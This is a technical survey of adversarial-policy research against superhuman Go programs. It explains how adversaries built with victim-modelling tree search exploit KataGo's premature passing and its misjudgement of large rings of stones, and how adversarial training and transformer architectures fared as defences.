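The modified search in step 2 starts from ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. Write $B(c)$ for the second term of KataGo's selection rule, the bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. If $V(c)$ is the average value of move $c$ for the player who is searching, each step down the tree follows one of two rules:

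$$\text{own turn: } \arg\max_c\,[V(c) + B(c)] \qquad \text{opponent's turn: } \arg\min_c\,[V(c) - B(c)]$$

On the opponent's turn, the search looks for the reply that is worst for the searching player. It finds that reply with the searching player's own network, which assumes that the opponent evaluates positions the same way, as is true in self-play. An adversary that searched this way would predict that the victim will avoid every trap the adversary's own network recognizes.

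Adversarial tree search, or A-MCTS, keeps the first rule and replaces the second. On the victim's turn, it gives the position to the victim's network and draws a move at random from the victim's policy:

$$\text{victim's turn: } c \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the position. It also changes how positions count. The averages $V$ and the visit counts $N$ now include only positions where the adversary is to move, plus finished games. This is presumably because the adversary's network has trained only on positions where it was to move, and its estimates elsewhere would mean little. After the last playout, the adversary picks a move at random, with higher probability for moves that collected more of these counted positions.

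Suppose, for example, that a move sets a trap that only one reply can refute. The adversary wins 95% of the time if the victim misses that reply and 5% if the victim plays it. The adversary's own network identifies the refutation, so an ordinary search soon sends nearly every playout through it, the trap's average value sinks towards 0.05, and the search avoids the move. Now suppose the victim's policy gives the refutation a probability of only 2%. Adversarial search sends about 98 playouts in 100 through other replies, so the average comes out near 0.93 and the search chooses the move.

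Sampling the victim's moves from its raw policy underestimates the victim if it searches before it moves. With a search of any size, it would probably try a reply with a 2% probability, find that it works and switch to it. Wang and colleagues describe four variants, which differ in how accurately they predict the victim's move.

| Variant | How it predicts the victim's move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
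| A-MCTS-S (sample) | Draws from the victim's policy | One evaluation of the victim's network per victim position |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Draws from the policy averaged over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo itself does before choosing a move | Up to 8 times as many evaluations of the victim |
| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | Runs the victim's entire search at every victim position | Multiplied by the victim's number of visits |
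| A-MCTS-VM (victim model) | Draws from a copy of the victim's network that has learned to predict the victim's moves against this adversary | Same as the first during play, plus the training of a second network; needs the victim's weights |

Running the victim's search can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues took the adversary that had trained only against victims without search and matched it against KataGo with 8 visits. It won 15% of games with plain sampling and 88% with the recursive variant. But when KataGo had 16 visits, even the recursive variant won only 8%. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, a recursive adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million evaluations per move, which is too many for training.

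They therefore trained both adversaries with plain sampling, which was enough for the second one. Symmetry averaging didn't improve its results, and the recursive variant didn't help at up to 128 victim visits, because plain sampling was already winning nearly every game. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own didn't help either. A search that ignores the victim's reading ahead can still beat a victim that reads ahead thousands of positions, probably because the victim's search inherits its network's misjudgements.

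The fourth variant is only a proposal. In principle, the predicting network could start from random weights, which would remove the need for the victim's weights. However, Wang and colleagues expect that the network would then need at least tens of millions of examples to learn to imitate a Go program.

### Telling an exploit from a stronger player

A high win rate alone doesn't show that an adversary has found a weakness, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or giving the copy more visits per move. Wang and colleagues therefore also track the computing power that an adversary uses in training and in play. Training their two adversaries took 0.13% and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The first was reliable only against victims without search, but the second, with 600 visits, beat victims that searched far more than it did.

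Low training compute also doesn't show that a win over KataGo is an attack. A better training method might produce a stronger Go player than KataGo with far less compute. That would be an important result, but Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack. They look for a cycle, in which a third player loses to the victim but beats the adversary. In their experiments, the third player was a human amateur. An adversary that loses to an amateur can't be winning through general skill, so its success must come from something specific to the victim.

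A cycle is good evidence of an exploit, but an exploit can exist without one. A strong human player who learned the adversary's trick would beat both KataGo and the amateur, so those three players would not form a cycle even though the human was using the same weakness. Looking for a cycle works as well as it does partly because adversaries start from random weights and learn little Go beyond what they need.

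The masked runner test changes one thing about the victim and checks whether the adversary's advantage disappears. Unlike a table of wins and losses, this can show what the adversary exploits.

### What success and failure prove

An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the adversary wins a fraction $w$ of its games, with colours alternating and no draws, the bound is $2w - 1$, apart from sampling error. The 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search gives a bound of 0.80, and the 65% win rate at 800 visits gives 0.30.

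The bound holds even if the adversary's search predicts the victim badly or its training stops too early, because the win rate comes from games against the real victim. As Timbers and colleagues point out, an attacker can therefore take shortcuts. If the victim is slow, for example, the attacker can train a faster imitation of it and use that in the search. The resulting adversary may be weaker, but its win rate against the real victim still gives a valid bound.

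Comparing two lower bounds is riskier. The drop from 0.80 to 0.30 might mean that search removed much of AlphaZero's weakness, or that this attack works poorly against search. Wang and colleagues later beat KataGo in most games even when it used far more than 800 visits. KataGo is a different program, but that result is a reason not to treat the 65% as the most an attack can achieve against programs that search.

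Failed attacks are harder still to interpret. An adversary can fall short because its training budget was too small, its starting point was unlucky, or its curriculum got stuck. In the robot sumo experiments, for example, a fighter that falls over loses at once, so the adversaries couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle them in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the victims' ordinary self-play opponents did, so training had not found the best response.

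Tseng and colleagues saw something similar in Go. They alternated between training an adversary and training a victim to resist it. Three of the victims seemed unusually hard to beat, but the last adversary in the series beat all three. The earlier adversaries had probably settled on strategies that small changes couldn't improve, even though better ones existed.

A failed attack shows only that one method, using a certain amount of computing power, didn't find a weakness. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues measure a program's resistance partly by how much computing power it takes to train an adversary that beats it, though that amount can fall when someone finds a more efficient way to search.

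## Two attacks on KataGo and what they exploit

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo wins by getting it to pass too early. They then blocked early passing and trained a second adversary, which learned to capture a huge group of stones that KataGo could easily have saved. Both attacks mainly targeted KataGo's "Latest" network.

### The passing attack

The first adversary fences off a small territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where they have no realistic chance of surviving. A human would say that KataGo owns almost everything outside the corner and has won. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary therefore gets points for its corner, while KataGo's much larger area counts for nobody because the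 scattered stones are still on the board.

This worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against Latest without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on a V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the 15,881 days estimated for Latest.

To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% every time. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network was typically off by less than two points in these positions, so a neural network can judge them correctly.

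Untrained scripts can exploit some of this weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote one that plays random legal moves and passes when that would win. It won every game against an older KataGo checkpoint playing without search. A script that plays random moves around the edge did best against Latest, winning 45% of its games as White. The scripts' wins as White usually came from the komi, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

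### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players found this result unimpressive. In the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several objected that KataGo would have won these games under any rules humans use, and lost only because a computer scored the board without removing dead stones. Some also claimed that KataGo had trained under different rules that made passing correct, so the researchers had merely changed the game.

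That last claim is wrong. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network takes the current rules as an input. The rules in the experiment were among the more common ones in training. These rules remove dead stones only inside pass-alive groups, and KataGo's groups in these games weren't pass-alive. One of the researchers replied that KataGo would have lost the sample games under every form of area scoring it has ever supported. KataGo also has an option to pass sooner, as a courtesy to human opponents, but the researchers had switched it off.

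The effect of search also supports them. Under the same rules, the attack no longer works when KataGo uses 32 visits per move, because a little reading ahead shows that two passes would lose the game. If the rules had made passing correct, more search would not have changed the move. At least one critic withdrew the objection for this reason.

But the same fact supports a better objection, that nobody designed the network to play alone. It suggests moves and evaluations, and the search is supposed to catch its mistakes. In the Reddit discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, submitted by xutw21, a commenter argued that breaking one component says little about the complete program. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, called this a fair criticism and said they wanted to attack KataGo with more search.

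Wang and colleagues first blocked the passing trick by adding a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it to pass until its only legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games. The rule barely affected KataGo's ordinary strength. Against the original, the modified program won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when each side used 2,048 visits. They trained the second adversary against this modified version.

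### How the cyclic attack works

*Game analysis*, a page by the same researchers, follows one of the second adversary's games move by move. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The commentary is by Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert.

1. **Moves 1–19.** The adversary, playing White, makes poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human would agree that Black is well ahead.
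2. **Move 20.** The adversary begins to build the bait in the top left. This is a small group with a "square four", an interior of four points in a 2×2 block, which is too compact to make two eyes. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere, the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.
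3. **Moves 74–188.** The stones KataGo has placed around the bait join up into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, so that it now has stones on both sides of it. For more than 100 moves KataGo could rescue the ring with a simple move, one that even someone who had played for a few months might find.
4. **Move 189.** The adversary closes the last way out. The ring has neither two eyes nor enough liberties to win the capturing race, and nothing can save it.
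5. **Moves 190–298.** The game continues for another 109 moves, but the loss of the ring is too large to make up. The adversary wins by 83.5 points.

The bait can be dead as long as it stays on the board while the adversary fills the ring's liberties from inside and outside. The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the program playing elsewhere in the meantime, often with the slack moves typical of Go programs that are far ahead.

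In a second game, against Latest with 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimated chance of winning drops late, from 91% at move 248 to less than 1% two moves later. It is back above 99% at move 254, falls below 1% at move 266, returns to 99% at move 268 and falls again at move 272. The adversary captures the ring on the next move. A ko fight during these moves may explain some of the swings. In most games, however, the estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

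The adversary first learned a different strategy, which after about 220 million training steps was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It drew KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded the group with ko fights and stones in atari, and captured it when KataGo filled one of its own last liberties. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the adversary's usual method at around 270 million steps, but it didn't begin to set traps deep enough to beat a searching opponent consistently until near 500 million. The final version was trained for 545 million steps.

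### Results against a searching opponent

The final adversary used 600 visits per move in the following matches. "Modified" means that KataGo could not pass early.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest, modified | No search | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Latest | No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Latest, modified | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
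| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| Latest | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Latest | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The high win rate against unmodified KataGo shows that the attack doesn't depend on the ban on passing. In the sample games on the researchers' page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary wins by 47.5 to 133.5 points at 4,096 visits, and its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives up most of the board for the chance to capture the ring, so it loses badly when the capture fails. The adversary wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger, the same sizes on which it manages to build the ring.

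Training took about 14% of the computing power used for Latest, but the attack gained most of its strength earlier. A version trained with 4.7% won 64.6% of games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%.

A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and it is about a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used when it beat professionals. But icosaplex, a commenter in the Reddit thread, wrote that programs in serious competitions typically use high millions or tens of millions of visits. The 10-million-visit victim ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish in a reasonable time, which made it somewhat weaker than it would have been with the same number of visits on one thread.

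### What search changes

The adversary's win rate drops as KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested individual positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and picked the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. More search corrects many of these mistakes, and a modest increase is enough for some.

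The fully trained adversary sets traps that take more moves to play out. The researchers compared 25 games that an earlier version won against KataGo at low search with 25 that the final version won against it at 10 million visits. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in the earlier version's wins, and 8.4 moves after in the final version's. Two more moves is a large difference because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five.

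A billion visits can fail because the network that misjudges the ring also guides the search. It rates a move that saves the ring no higher than a move on the other side of the board, since both lead to positions with a value near 99%, so nothing steers the search towards the danger. One player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* found that after 10,000 visits in such a position, KataGo had visited every move on the board at least 50 times. The values fall only along lines that continue almost to the capture, and the search must visit many of those lines before they outweigh the misjudged positions in the average. Each extra move in the trap makes the required search much larger.

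The adversary lost nine of its 50 games at a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position but then let the ring escape. The researchers replayed these five moments with the recursive search, which also simulates the victim's reading. It found the right move every time, in two cases with only 10 simulated visits. A better version of the same attack would therefore probably score above the 82% in the table.

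### A beginner completes the cycle

One of the researchers, a Go novice, played the second adversary twice and won both games, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The same researcher also beat the passing adversary by very large margins.

Two games against one person are little evidence, so the researchers also ran the adversary on the public Go server KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, followed by the stronger dan ranks, so 17 kyu is a beginner's level. GNU Go, a much older free program, ranks at about 10 or 11 kyu on the same server. If those ranks are right, GNU Go should usually beat the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo. The researchers report no match between GNU Go and the adversary.

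KataGo certainly beats novices, so this completes the cycle. However, the adversary chose its moves assuming that its human opponents would play like KataGo, and a more accurate model of humans might have helped it somewhat. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have changed much, because the adversary also does poorly against some versions of KataGo.

The clearest example is a very early checkpoint with a network no bigger than the adversary's. This checkpoint is far weaker than Latest, but the adversary got worse at beating it while getting better at beating Latest. When the early checkpoint escapes the trap, it seems to do so by accident. When it is ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive captures, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group. Latest has learned not to waste moves this way, so the cyclic attack works better on it.

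### Transfer to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

To test whether other programs share the fault, the researchers played the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. At these settings, both programs win most of their games against Latest with 128 visits, which the researchers estimate is already around superhuman level.

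A 17-kyu player would normally score far less than 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. By Elo's formula, that score corresponds to a rating 575 points below ELF OpenGo's. The earlier estimate for ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits was 4395, so this match alone would rate the adversary at about 3820, almost level with the best human in 2022. General skill can't explain this result. In the wins against Leela Zero shown on the researchers' page *Transfer*, the adversary owned the entire board at the end and won by 354.5 and 367.5 points, the largest margins possible with a komi of 6.5.

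The other programs may be more vulnerable than the low win rates suggest, because the adversary had learned the habits of one opponent. Its search kept predicting KataGo's moves even when it was playing Leela Zero. Setting up the ring takes more than a hundred moves, and an unexpected reply at any point can ruin the plan, even if the opponent doesn't see the danger. A human attacker can adapt to such replies. According to the researchers' page *Human games*, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits by carrying out the cyclic attack by hand. The 6.1% therefore measures how well this particular adversary transfers, and is only a loose lower limit on Leela Zero's weakness.

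The forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* contains more direct evidence of a shared fault. David Wu says there that he had shown cyclic groups to ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier, and that both had a lot of trouble with them. So at least one expert already knew about the misjudgement, but nobody had shown that an opponent could force such positions in game after game.

### Evidence from inside the network

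Something other than the ring, such as the bait or the size of the group, might confuse the network. To test this, Wang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. In one pair from a real game, they changed only the colour of a single stone. This left the best next move and every group's liberties and safety the same, and changed the score by at most one point. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two positions very differently. As with the masked runner, changing one feature removes the effect, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

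They also looked for where in the network the processing of the two boards diverges. Latest passes a position through about 40 layers in sequence. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. Up to layer 25, the activations for the ring and the broken ring are fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differ across the whole board.

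The same channels also differ between Latest and a later checkpoint trained on ring positions, when both networks are given the same ring. As a control, the researchers made a similar small change to a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out. In a position where the ring was safe, the channels differed again, but less strongly.

This locates a symptom of the error, but perhaps not its source. Across whole layers, the checkpoints with and without ring practice begin to differ clearly at around layer 21, so the mistake may start there and become obvious only at layer 26. The researchers also didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, which would have tested more directly what the channels do.

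### Wu's theory of the misjudgement

According to Wu, the network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. In his simplified version, it starts anywhere in the group, follows the stones in every direction, and counts liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. This works for groups shaped like a tree, because every branch ends. But if the group forms a ring, the count "just keeps walking around the cycle over and over", as Wu puts it, and the network counts the same liberties two, three or four times.

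The design of the network makes such a shortcut plausible. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so information about a distant part of a group has to pass from stone to stone through many layers. Suppose a line of twelve stones has one liberty per stone. A stone in the middle could receive a count of five from one side and six from the other, add its own liberty, and get the correct total of twelve. If the twelve stones form a ring, the counts keep circulating and include the same liberties again. After one lap, the count from each side is twelve, for a total of about 24, and after two laps the total is about 48. Overcounting like this would make a group on the verge of capture look extremely safe.

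A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that the shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so training does little to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are so common that the network handles them well. Even for large rings, the faulty shortcut is often right that the group is safe, because eyes that would be false in another group can be real in a ring.

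*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises a doubt about this theory. KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties, so miscounting around a ring might not be the whole story. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles interior liberties unless there is a large ring, in which case it consistently fails. The error goes away if the ring is broken but the inner group stays sealed in, and it makes no difference whether most of the ring's liberties are inside or outside.

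Players on the Online Go Server's forum noticed what looked like the opposite mistake. In some positions the adversary has the ring, and KataGo starts a complicated ko fight or plays elsewhere when it could simply capture the ring. Another participant answered that a network that hasn't learned a concept will make errors in both directions. The theory may explain this mistake without that argument, because if the network overcounts the liberties of any ring, it will also evaluate an enemy ring as too strong to attack.

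Two other facts suggest that a plain counting error is probably too simple an explanation. First, KataGo sometimes also misjudges a ring with one stone missing, although a count that strictly followed connected stones would stop at the gap. The network may be treating stones as connected when the opponent can't easily separate them. Second, KataGo's code already gives the network liberty counts, to remedy older blunders in which programs failed to notice that they could capture a very large group. However, judging a group's safety also involves eyes and the liberties it will have several moves later.

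Wu doesn't insist on the details, but he was more than 70% confident in the general picture, which is that a network that passes information between neighbours encountered too few large rings in training to learn how to evaluate them. The paired positions fit that picture well, but they show only when the error occurs. Nobody in these exchanges had traced the calculation through the network.

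## Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo may misjudge large rings because its training included too few of them, so its developers began adding more in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tested the retrained program, along with two defences of their own. They thought Go should be a favourable case for defence, because the programs are far stronger than any human and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. The cyclic attack is also consistent enough that a human can teach a novice to stop it. Even so, they trained an adversary that beat each of the defended programs.

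### Three meanings of robustness

Nobody expects a Go program to win every game, so Tseng and colleagues give three definitions of a robust program.

One definition of robustness compares the program with a person. It uses an imaginary observer who knows everything about a game and can let a human of ordinary skill make single decisions in the program's place. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there is no moment at which the human would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The observer picks the moment so that the human doesn't have to guess when the program is about to blunder. The improvement must be deliberate to rule out lucky habits, such as the needless captures that sometimes save beginners from the cyclic attack.

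Another definition measures what an attack costs. Let $C(\alpha)$ be the computing power needed to train an adversary $\alpha$. The program's training-compute robustness at level $p$ is the cost of the cheapest adversary that beats it in at least a fraction $1-p$ of games:

$$R_p = \min_{\alpha}\,\{\,C(\alpha) : \text{win rate of } \alpha \ge 1-p\,\}$$

The adversary must not use more computing power per move than the program. Nobody can try every possible attack, so experiments give only upper limits on $R_p$. Even without experiments, $R_{0.5}$ can't exceed the computation needed to train the program, because repeating that training produces an equal that should win half the games.

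Under the remaining definition, a robust program should correct its mistakes when it searches more, so Tseng and colleagues measure how fast its results improve as its visits increase. For comparison, they have the program play a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. If it needs far more search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy, the extra search does little to fix the weakness.

### Training on hand-made positions

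At first, KataGo started about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring already on the board. If one side captures a ring that the network considered safe, training on the result corrects the network's estimate. Online players found more kinds of ring, the developers added some of them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. About two months in, Wu reported in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's judgements had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

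The original adversary eventually stopped winning, but adversaries that were trained further kept winning. The table shows their results against successive KataGo networks. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
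|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 ("Latest"), no ring positions | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The original adversary's cost is 10% here, compared with the earlier figure of 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of what Latest cost to train.)

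The adversaries differ in training and starting point as well as in the networks they attacked, so the rise in win rate from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't show that the networks became easier to beat. The "big" adversary, named after its large, oblong rings, won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network won 27%, so its lower win rate partly reflects a poor attack.

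Known attacks were easy to block. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the adversary that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits was winning 3%. But the researchers started from the adversary that had played the May 2023 network and trained the big adversary to beat the May 2024 network in only 293 more GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 chip), about 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days KataGo's own training had used by then. The adversary was still improving when they stopped.

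Training on the positions made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary won 72% of games against Latest even when Latest used 10 million visits, while the retrained adversaries won a smaller share against opponents using only 65,536. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training had taught KataGo to defend against many variants of the attack, leaving a narrower set that still worked.

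### The gift attack

KataGo's December 2023 network had another weakness that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by training a new adversary from an early checkpoint of the original one, which did not yet build rings. Training the new adversary took 6% as much compute as training the KataGo network, and it won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits. The researchers estimate that the network is superhuman at 64 visits.

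The attack relies on the superko rule. Suppose KataGo is White and has one stone in a space next to a dead black group. White adds a second stone, and Black captures both. If White then captured the black stone that made the capture, the whole board would be the same as before White added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. Black gets another move in the area, makes a second eye and brings the dead group back to life.

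*Positional adversarial training*, a page by the same researchers, follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is 98%. From move 206 it safely offers two stones several times. After the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board at move 263, the same offer is a blunder. KataGo makes the offer again at move 344, the adversary captures the stones, and two moves later the adversary's group is alive. KataGo is still ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

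Wu explained the mistake in comments on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but usually the moves come in a different order and superko doesn't matter. Changing the superko rule in KataGo's input made no difference to its predictions in these positions. He therefore thinks the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless and misses the rare exception. That would explain why it fails to detect the danger, but less well why it plays the move, since the gift gains nothing even without superko.

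Search corrects this mistake more easily than a misjudged ring because the mistake plays out within two or three moves. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine suggests that the attack needs KataGo to search the area just enough to favor the gift, but not enough to find the reply. An attacker can't make this trap deeper the way the cyclic adversary did with its rings.

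The gift adversary won no games against Latest, even when Latest used only four visits. Wu found that older networks also misevaluate the positions from the gift attack, so the ring positions probably did not create this blind spot. The adversary had just specialised in leading the December 2023 network into it. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

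### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add only positions that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to find weaknesses before attackers did by automating the process. Starting from Latest and the original adversary, they trained the victim until its results against the adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated both steps nine times.

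During each defence step, the victim played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so the games against the adversary supplied about 10% of its training data. In preliminary trials, it often lost much of its ordinary strength when the share was 20% or more, and it improved more slowly against the adversary when the share was 5% or less.

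With 256 visits, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current adversary, but seldom all of them. With at least 16 visits, it also usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. Each adversary beat the victims from earlier rounds, and most also beat the victim they had trained against, at least when that victim used little search.

The later victims were not better at ordinary Go, however. With 4,096 visits each, Latest beats the ninth victim in 66% of games. The ninth victim beats the original adversary, which beats Latest, so the three programs form a cycle without a human amateur. The defence weakened the ninth victim somewhat at ordinary Go, but its rating of about 5,017 is still far above the best human's.

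After the ninth defence step, Tseng and colleagues trained one last adversary, using 26% as much compute as the ninth victim's training had taken. The adversary won 59% of games when that victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having played that network in training, which suggests that the two networks shared some weaknesses even though they were trained quite differently.

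This last adversary had learned from every earlier round, an advantage an outside attacker wouldn't have. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries without using any of the intermediate victims. One started from the same early checkpoint as the gift attack and took less than 5% as much compute to train as the victim. Tseng and colleagues call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in atari. It gets the victim to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them that the opponent normally can't cut. When it threatens to cut one, the victim connects, fills one of its own last liberties and loses the whole ring. The other adversary started from the finished original and took 9% as much compute to train as the victim. *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the researchers' pages, reports that this adversary opens the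 game by passing several times, for reasons the researchers can't fully explain.

These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games against the ninth victim at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. More search helps against these two attacks, but the last adversary's 42% win rate shows that the victim has weaknesses that remain even with far more search. Both new adversaries had stopped improving, but longer training might still have led to a breakthrough, as it did for the original one.

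### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

More training was one possible remedy. A different network design might be another if, as Wu's theory suggests, the design causes the misjudgement. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of 2×2 points. Each transformer layer can pass information directly between any two patches, whereas a convolutional layer passes it only between neighbouring points.

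Researchers trained a 16-layer network by self-play for 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of what KataGo has used. It was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computing power, so it needed a lot of search to play at the top level. They estimated its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3974 with 65,536 visits. It ranked ninth on the KGS server.

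The team also paid two professionals to play against the program (see *Vision transformer*). It beat Yilun Yang (7 dan) and split two games with Ryan Li (4 dan). Li won the first game, in which he used the "flying dagger", a corner opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed until its developers added special training positions. He avoided the opening in the second game and lost.

At 512 visits, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer without further training. After 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This isn't a very damaging result by the definition based on training compute, because the adversary's training, including the earlier training, took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. The result still matters for human robustness, because the adversary again won by capturing a ring of stones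 that an amateur would know how to save.

A test on an 11×11 board gives more direct evidence. In a position that Black is winning, the transformer with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly. A 16-layer network might be too shallow to follow a ring around a full-size board, but this explanation is less convincing on 11×11.

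For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in much the same way. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they improved at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength. The new adversary also often beat the convolutional network, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

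These results count against the part of Wu's theory that says convolution is a cause of the weakness, but they are consistent with the other part, that training includes too few large rings. The transformer learned from its own self-play, without any of KataGo's special positions. Tseng and colleagues think the likely causes are self-play against a single, identical opponent or some more general limit of deep learning.

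A hybrid network gave more encouraging results, though on an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer blocks in a network called ResTNet. They trained a 10-block version and an ordinary convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original adversary 720 times, from 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The adversary won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet.

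The networks were trained on the same data, so the gap is good evidence that architecture affects how much a network learns about rings. The gap doesn't show that ResTNet would withstand an attack, because Ju and colleagues didn't train an adversary against it. The pure transformer also looked nearly immune until the adversary adapted to it.

ResTNet still judged the rings unreliably, although it was no longer confidently wrong on average. It predicts each point's final owner on a scale from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). Its mean squared error on the ring positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Predicting 0, or "undecided", for every point would give an error of about 1.

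### Poor generalisation or too little training?

Tseng and colleagues think the networks fail to generalise. The rings in these attacks have large or small groups inside them, and some involve kos or bamboo joints, but a human who knows how to stop one almost certainly knows how to stop them all. The networks learned to handle the rings they had encountered, but then lost to slightly different ones.

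In his comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu writes that ring fights differ in the size of the ring, the kind of eye it has, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has and whether kos are involved. The number of combinations is enormous. An adversary finds one or two that work and gains little by looking for more, so blocking those leaves most of the others open. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but they come up often enough in self-play for the programs to learn them fairly well.

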